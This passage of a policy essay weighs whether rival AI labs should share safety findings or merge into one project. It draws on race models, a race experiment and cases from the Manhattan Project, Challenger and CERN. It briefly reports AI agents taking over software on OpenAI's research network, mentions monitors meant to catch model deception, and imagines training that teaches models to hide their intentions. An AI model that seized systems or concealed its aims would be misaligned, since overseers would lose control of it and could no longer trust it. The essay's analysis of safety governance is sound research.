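The result requires that some level of capability be entirely safe and that firms know where it is. In Gan's model, labs always run some risk and choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't reward a rival for holding back. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances, if the danger grows with the distance above the threshold. Their model also doesn't treat sharing as a choice, because it has a single threshold for both firms, as if they already had the same safety knowledge.

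### Sharing capability findings and revealing a lead

The case against openness is older and stronger for capability findings than for safety findings. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) says openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations. He separates this from openness about things such as source code. His central concern is that openness could intensify a race in which developers accept more risk to be first. *Strategies for differential divulgation of key ideas in AI*, a forum post about his argument, points out that a leading lab probably gets a head start if everyone keeps their insights private. A lab with a six-month lead can spend four months on safety tests and still finish first, but not if publication cuts its lead to one month.

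This seems to contradict Gan's finding that publication ends the race, but Gan assumes that labs publish all their findings immediately. If labs wait a few months to publish, or publish only some findings, the leaders are close together and any of them can still win by hurrying. Gan acknowledges that delayed releases restore part of the race and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, who are not included in the model. Frontier labs don't publish everything immediately, so Bostrom's worry fits the present industry better than Gan's finding does.

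A lab can also intensify a race just by revealing how far ahead it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that each have a level of capability and choose a level of safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level.

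Suppose two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities can fall between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. In the last case, a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety just enough to stay in front. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if the teams mind losing less and capability matters little compared with taking risks.

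Emery-Xu, Park and Trager replied in 2022 that this model makes the more capable team certain to win. When luck also affects who wins, a narrow lead isn't worth a large risk. They found that revealing capabilities is harmful only in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees a win. In less decisive races, revealing them helps because a team that wrongly thinks it is behind may take dangerous shortcuts. Gan's figures also depend heavily on how decisive the race is. If a head start were half as valuable, the risk from three racing labs would be 49% instead of 75%.

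Hidden progress can also make restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's capabilities only after a delay, when a model goes on sale. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can hold back only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators who track internal progress could shorten the delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use information about a rival's progress to respond if it breaks its word.

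Most safety findings reveal little about who is ahead, apart from warnings about what an unreleased model can do.

### Joint research and trust

Sharing may also reduce risk by making later agreements easier, even if it does little for safety directly. Askell and colleagues include joint work on research and engineering among four strategies for getting AI companies to cooperate. In their model, a company cooperates if

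p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d,

where p is its estimate of the chance that the other company will cooperate. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only the other does, and d if neither does. With payoffs of 10, 0, 8 and 4, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival. If cooperating alone paid 2 instead of 0, it would need to be only a little more than half sure.

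Working together on safety could increase trust between labs by letting each see how seriously the other takes the subject. That trust can then build on itself, but Askell and colleagues warn that distrust does too. Although Armstrong and colleagues worry about revealing capabilities, they agree that secrecy can interfere with trust, and they list shared discoveries among the ways to make rivals less hostile.

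This argument assumes that trust built in one area extends to another. OpenAI and Anthropic could honestly exchange jailbreaks for years and still doubt each other's promises about the pace of development. Evidence from the nuclear industry suggests that outside enforcement helps. Nuclear operators share good practice through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects them. Askell and colleagues note that this programme is generally considered more successful than a similar one in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

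### What people do when they learn of a danger

The argument that labs offset safety gains by going faster applies to findings that make development safer. Many findings show that development is more dangerous than a lab thought. In Gan's model, a month's delay by a racing lab lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083 if the full-speed risk is 75%, but by only 0.017 if it is 25%. A lab that wrongly believes the risk is 25% therefore has more reason to slow down when it learns the risk is 75%. The offset argument is weakest for negative results, weaknesses and incident reports, provided that labs respond to the level of danger.

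*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) casts some doubt on that. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers played a repeated game. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved her one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that she would suffer a setback if she won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

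People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The state of the race mattered more. In the fullest analyses, which covered 338 players, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds of an unsafe choice by more than 80%. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

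The findings about rivals and falling behind came from exploratory analyses, after the researchers' planned predictions had failed. The risk in the game also fell on the individual player, while an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Volunteers playing for small stakes may not behave like executives, either. Still, the experiment gives little support to either side of the argument about sharing. If people barely respond to a change in risk from 60% to 90%, a safety method may do little to speed them up, or a warning to slow them down.

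Evidence about real developers is mostly anecdotal, and the evidence from July 2026 is mixed. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests, but only after finding signs of trouble in its own records, so this doesn't show that a rival's bad news is enough to slow a lab down. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over software on its research network.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well the safety measures that leading developers have adopted in common work over the long term. No study seems to have measured whether labs speed up after receiving a safety method from a rival. Embedded evaluators could start to measure this by recording a lab's planned training and release dates before it receives an important finding, then checking whether the lab changes them afterwards.

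## How safety findings travel inside a single joint project

Rival labs that joined in a single project would have no competitor in their own market to hide safety findings from. The earlier comparison of rival labs with a joint project's internal teams was based on the assumption that those teams tell each other everything. But teams in large technical programmes have often shared much less than that, even without a commercial competitor.

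### What a merger would remove

A team in a joint project loses no customers by telling another team how it stopped a model from cheating. This matters most for dual-use methods like training on human feedback, which private agreements between rivals handle badly. In a joint project, the team that shares a method and the team that receives it have the same managers, who decide what to do with it.

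Competition law would no longer restrict everyday exchanges between staff. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements between separate parties, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a company can't conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. Staff could therefore discuss unreleased models, training budgets and release dates, which are risky for competitors to discuss. Getting permission to merge would be harder. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case for centralising Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do). It mentions strong legal pressure against monopolies as one reason to doubt that centralisation is inevitable.

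The merged research teams could also use one set of software. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, its tools worked badly with some of them. In a joint project, a researcher who found that a monitor missed one kind of attack could run the same test on every model the project owned. But a mistake in the shared software would also affect every model, just as one fault in Irregular's tests affected four developers.

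Merging would also remove some reasons to share. Forethought points out that competing projects have an incentive to scrutinise each other's systems, and to publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Without competitors, a joint project might show outsiders less of its work. Its own teams could still race each other.

### Secrecy and openness in the Manhattan Project

The United States built the first atomic bombs in a single project under Army General Leslie Groves. He relied on compartmentalisation, giving staff only the information their tasks required. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves was the only person who knew about the entire project. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Many workers learned what they had been working on only when they heard about Hiroshima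 on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Goldberg (1995) explains in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' contributions were crucial but saw them as one component among many. Someone with that view would understandably resist telling physicists about the rest of the project. Secrecy also let him make decisions without much regard for ordinary politics, which Atomic Archive describes as a great advantage.

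J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, insisted that his scientists needed weekly colloquia and other exchanges to solve difficult problems. He got them, but the Nuclear Museum describes this openness as an exception for the top scientists at Los Alamos, and it did not extend outside the laboratory.

Open sharing inside Los Alamos carried a risk of leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stricter limits on sharing might have reduced what he could pass on, though he would have needed to know much of it anyway to work on the design.

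The Manhattan Project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a separate site from the Los Alamos laboratory. If enough enriched uranium collects in one place, it can start an accidental chain reaction and give off a deadly burst of radiation. The amount needed is much smaller when the uranium is dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Physicists at Los Alamos knew this, but the people who stored and moved the uranium at Oak Ridge did not.

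Los Alamos found out about the problem because one of its physicists, Emilio Segrè, visited the plant. It then sent Richard Feynman. Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, a biographical sketch, quotes his recollection that conditions were even worse than Segrè had reported. Workers were wheeling glass containers of uranium solution around the plant. Segrè had noticed some large lots of boxes but missed others. The army told Feynman not to inform the employees of the danger. On his colleagues' advice, he replied that Los Alamos couldn't be responsible for the plant's safety if the employees weren't told, and the army let him explain the danger to them.

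Most of this comes from Feynman, who liked a good story and told this one decades later. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge From Nuclear Disaster*, a local visitors' page, also credits him with pointing out possible nuclear safety problems at the Y-12 plant, but it may well rely on the same story.

If his account is broadly right, it shows a weakness in compartmentalisation that has nothing to do with competition. The rule works only if somebody can tell in advance who needs to know what. An officer dividing up the work could easily see that a bomb designer needed to know how neutrons behave in water, but he was much less likely to see that a storekeeper stacking boxes needed to know it too. Safety findings are particularly likely to cause this problem because they often concern an interaction between two jobs that looked separate.

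Los Alamos and the plant both answered to Groves, so the army had to listen when Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant. A rival company would lack this advantage. For example, Anthropic could warn OpenAI that a test environment looked unsafe, but it couldn't make OpenAI close it.

### Warnings that stopped at managers

Warnings at NASA failed to reach the people who decided when to launch the space shuttle, even though NASA had no commercial rival in running the shuttle and its engineers didn't need Groves's permission to talk to each other.

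The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Marshall's booster managers were supposed to report serious problems to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme in Texas, and through him to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters.

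The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the trouble to a test in 1977. Thiokol had predicted that pressure would close the joint, but the test showed that it opened. Thiokol reported the result but didn't think it mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed and called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He drafted two memos of objection, which his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol, which could have redesigned the joint, apparently never received copies, so it had the test result but didn't know how seriously some Marshall engineers took it.

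Later warnings went into routine reports that did not reach Aldrich's office. The Commission found that a 1983 change meant to streamline the reporting rules had removed the requirement to tell his office about flight safety problems and trends. Marshall went on writing monthly problem reports, but in 1984 and 1985 it sent none to managers at his level. Only one copy went to Aldrich's centre, addressed to an engineer in flight control.

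Engineers found only one damaged or leaking O-ring in this type of joint during the shuttle's first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such a problem. Marshall's director of quality assurance said afterwards that, if his staff had assembled the figures properly, the trend "just jumps off the page at you". Aldrich told the Commission that Marshall's booster office hadn't classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly in the reports it sent him, so no anomaly reports tracked the problem from flight to flight.

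In July 1985, after unexpectedly severe damage to a related joint, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal notice of a safety problem serious enough to stop a flight. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Commission, neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the Commission found no mention of the problem in several inches of paper from the final readiness reviews.

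On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Managers at Marshall challenged them, and Thiokol's executives overruled their own engineers and approved the launch. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle projects manager at Marshall, decided not to tell Aldrich about the dispute. The launch director, Gene Thomas, later said that if he had known, he wouldn't have launched below 53 degrees.

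*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view that the Challenger accident was predictable. The Commission also criticised a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. It found some commercial pressure too, concluding that Thiokol had reversed its position partly to accommodate a major customer. A joint AI project that hired contractors would have the same problem. But none of the people involved were keeping the O-ring data from a rival.

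In 2026, OpenAI's leaders similarly failed to grasp what staff had noticed weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A joint project would probably have more levels of management than OpenAI does, and managers at each level could make the same mistake.

### One budget and two laboratories

A merged organisation also has one budget, and whoever controls it can end an approach everywhere at once. This is often good. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman describes how the committee choosing a method of separating uranium considered the one he had worked on before he went to Los Alamos. He was impressed that its members could each raise a different point, remember what the others had said and settle on the best idea without repeating themselves. They chose another method, and his group had to stop. The same government was starting the laboratory at Los Alamos, so it could put the group's people to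 work there.

Committees sometimes make bad decisions, and in 1952 the American government gained some protection against this by founding a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence had pressed for it, partly because Teller thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, who then chaired the government's main committee of scientific advisers on atomic energy, was among those who thought it would waste scarce talent.

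At first he seemed to be right. Los Alamos tested a hydrogen device two months after Livermore opened, without needing its help, and Livermore's first two nuclear tests, in 1953, failed. A manager with a single laboratory and a tight budget could reasonably have dropped those designs and reassigned the people. Livermore survived, and by 1960 Polaris missiles at sea carried a light warhead it had designed.

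The laboratories competed for weapons assignments, so each had a reason to play down the faults in its own designs. But each employed people with the knowledge and security clearances to find faults in the other's. Checking each other's designs became more important after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, because the government then relied more on expert review. An AI project could do something similar by giving two teams separate leaders and budgets, and asking each to look for failures in the other's models.

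CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, uses two large teams for a different reason. Its Large Hadron Collider is too expensive to build twice, so scientists elsewhere can't easily repeat an experiment done there. CERN therefore has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, on the same machine. They differ in design, and each has its own collaboration of about 3,000 scientists.

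In 2012 the two collaborations searched their data separately for the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in 1964. Each hid the crucial part of its new data from its own analysts until they had fixed their methods, so that they couldn't adjust an analysis, perhaps unconsciously, until it gave the answer they wanted. On 4 July both announced a new particle at nearly the same mass. Each result met or very nearly met the usual standard for a discovery, which is a signal so strong that chance alone would produce it about once in 3.5 million tries. The teams later pooled their data to measure the mass more precisely.

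This is an example of a pattern that did well in Zollman's simulations, in which groups work apart for a limited time and then share. It doesn't prevent every error. In December 2015 both collaborations reported hints of another, much heavier particle, which had disappeared by August 2016 as more data came in. CERN could correct the error quickly because it kept collecting data and published the results. Its founding convention requires publication, and nobody at ATLAS stood to profit from withholding its Higgs boson results from CMS.

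An AI project could copy the procedure more cheaply than CERN can, because it would duplicate only the tests and train the model once. Two teams could write down their scoring rules before testing the same monitor on the same model, then compare results on an agreed day.

### What proposals for a joint AI project provide

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), one of the most detailed proposals, describes an international institution that would be the only one allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computing. Its security would resemble Groves's. Scientists would work in compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and face prison if they disclosed classified information. They couldn't work on similar AI projects after leaving, so job changes would no longer spread what they had learned.

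The consortium would also vet its research before sharing it with other scientists, including those from member countries, and Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for this. To rely less on models that nobody understands, the consortium might look for ways to get the same abilities from smaller ones. If it released those techniques, other people could apply them to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. A joint project is well placed to handle such a dual-use finding, since its own researchers could use the method safely while withholding it from outsiders.

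They acknowledge that centralising and suppressing safety research could be inefficient, and that a variety of approaches and research groups would probably make faster progress. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, although this would weaken security and control. They explain in some detail how to keep information inside the consortium, but not how one compartment would learn about another's failed experiment.

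Their historical examples are weaker than they look. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a project can stay secret even with 130,000 people working on it. Most Americans didn't know about the bomb, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies told the Soviet Union. They also cite CERN as a precedent for concentrating resources in one place, but CERN publishes its results.

*Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium and calls it the world's unified AGI safety project. The paper specifies closed facilities, an isolated network, clearances and strict access policies. Those measures would help prevent the theft of a dangerous model. But if they also restricted research notes, researchers within the project would work largely without each other's safety findings.

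Forethought is more doubtful about merging. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that one Western project would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. It expects such a project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative, and to leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. It thinks a single project's models would be harder to steal, but that thieves would try harder. More determined thieves would give managers a reason to tighten the compartments, which would also slow the spread of safety findings.

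It also describes two intermediate designs. In one, a central project would handle only safety testing and pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Several private companies could adapt and sell models nearly as good as the project's best. Because these models would be closely related, a safety method that worked for one company should transfer easily to the others. But the companies would still be competitors and could hide their findings for the usual reasons. In the other design, developers would remain separate but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. If they had to submit their failures along with their successes, that body could notice when two developers were about to repeat the same mistake.

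Forethought's later note *An international project to develop AGI* leans towards a joint project if several democratic governments oversee it. It takes as its template Intelsat, the consortium governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's nine founding members would include the United States, with 52% of the votes, and the countries that make essential chips and chipmaking equipment. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that no single country controlled them.

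The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. The founders would choose them by a two-thirds majority, and that choice would largely determine whether the project had parallel teams. The draft treaty covers who owns the project's intellectual property and who decides when to release model weights, but it has no rule on publishing safety findings. Its author has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to align AI systems with what people want.

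| Proposal | Access for people inside | Publication outside | Parallel teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Compartments and background checks | Only after vetting, even for member countries | One facility, or a network of fewer than ten labs |
| Forethought, central project with private companies | Companies adapt models close to the best | Suggests transparency about capabilities and risks | Several companies |
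| Forethought, international project | Founders each hold part of the weights | No rule on safety findings in the draft treaty | One or more contractors |

Forethought has also argued that international projects should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that can do AI research. A narrower project would leave more researchers outside it and free to publish, but they couldn't test their safety methods on the most important models unless the project gave them access.

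### Secrecy inside today's labs

A joint project would probably keep the habits of the labs that formed it, and at least one of those labs already compartmentalizes information. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and vetting of staff. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), this effort sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output.

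Under a policy OpenAI called "information tenting", employees could work only on projects for which they had specific clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Some staff found the rules very hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* repeats the remark and adds that the company later refined its approach.

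All three articles rely on the same newspaper report, which relied on unnamed sources. None of the articles gives an example of a safety finding that failed to reach people who needed it, but one is easy to imagine. A researcher might find that a certain kind of training teaches models to hide their intentions. She can't warn a team that is using it if she doesn't know the team exists, and the team can't ask her for help unless it knows about her work and has permission to describe its own.

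Tents also mean that some of a lab's staff can know a finding while others don't, so it is too simple to think of each rival lab as either having a finding or not. If OpenAI divides its staff this way, an Anthropic paper could reach an OpenAI engineer sooner than an internal memo, because reading the paper requires no clearance.

### The case for merging and the case for sharing

Consolidation would help most with findings that no company would willingly share, such as a training method that makes its product both safer and better. A joint project could also drop a failed approach and move its people to other work the same week, whereas a company that hears about a rival's failure has to decide whether to believe it. No careless developer would be left out of the exchange if the project were the only one, but a Western project wouldn't be the only one while Chinese developers continued on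 their own. Ending the race might also give researchers more time to use what they learned, though that would depend on whether other countries sped up in response.

Having several sets of managers gives rivals that share findings a different advantage. Thiokol's objections had to pass through Reinartz to reach Aldrich, so Reinartz could withhold them. When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's staff could read the announcement themselves, and they began searching their own records two days later. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been divisions of one project, a single manager could have decided that the news was too sensitive to circulate. Separate companies also have separate budgets, so if one executive loses faith in a method, work on it can continue elsewhere.

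This advantage depends on the rivals sharing their findings. If they publish nothing, each company's managers know only a fraction of what the industry has learned, which may well be worse than a badly run joint project. A joint project can also be run well, as Oppenheimer showed inside Los Alamos.

The choice therefore depends largely on whether commercial secrecy between companies stops more findings than security rules and management do inside one company. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI. An evaluator with access to several labs could start by picking twenty old safety findings from each lab and recording how long each finding took to reach the other teams that needed it, inside and outside the company. If findings often took as long to reach another team in the same company as to reach a competitor, merging would solve much less than its supporters hope.

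### What rivals could borrow

Labs could adopt some of the best features of these programmes without merging. After the Challenger accident, the Commission recommended a safety office that was independent of NASA's other programmes and reported directly to the head of the agency. The Commission had been surprised that nobody invited a safety representative to the discussion the night before the launch. A lab could do the same by letting its safety staff take objections directly to the chief executive or the board, and by requiring a named safety officer to sign off before any launch. It would have to keep protecting the safety office after the memory of an accident faded. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and investigators again blamed the organisation as well as the hardware.

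The labs could hold a version of Oppenheimer's colloquium. A few safety researchers from each company would meet every week or two to talk about what had failed, under an agreement not to discuss product plans or release dates. The meetings would suit negative results, which mostly fall outside the Frontier Model Forum's categories and which few people will bother to write up. Fuchs's spying is a reason to keep the group small and to leave out details that the others don't need.

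AI developers could also visit each other. Staff at Oak Ridge couldn't have asked Los Alamos about a danger they had never heard of, and Los Alamos learned about it only because Segrè went to Oak Ridge and looked. A Google engineer who spent a few days examining Anthropic's test environments might spot an open internet connection that Anthropic's own staff no longer noticed. Anthropic would worry about what else she might see, so it would probably show her the test machines but keep her away from unreleased models.

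A shared log of near misses would need clearer rules than NASA had. Marshall's booster office could leave O-ring erosion out of its anomaly reports because it didn't consider the damage an anomaly. The labs should agree in advance what counts as a near miss, and a lab shouldn't be able to leave out a kind of failure just because it considers the failure acceptable.

For important results, two labs could follow the example of ATLAS and CMS. If OpenAI believed that a new monitor caught nearly all attempts at deception, it could give the monitor to Anthropic, and each company could test it on its own models without seeing the other's figures. They would publish both sets of figures on a date fixed beforehand, whatever the results, so that neither company could quietly drop the exercise if its own results were embarrassing.

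Rivals lack the kind of authority that made Oak Ridge change its practices. A visiting engineer can report a danger, but only the host can decide to stop work. A government could supply some of that authority by requiring approval for the largest training runs, as in Forethought's second design, and by requiring the approving body to consider warnings from other labs. The companies would remain separate but would have to explain why they ignored each other's warnings.
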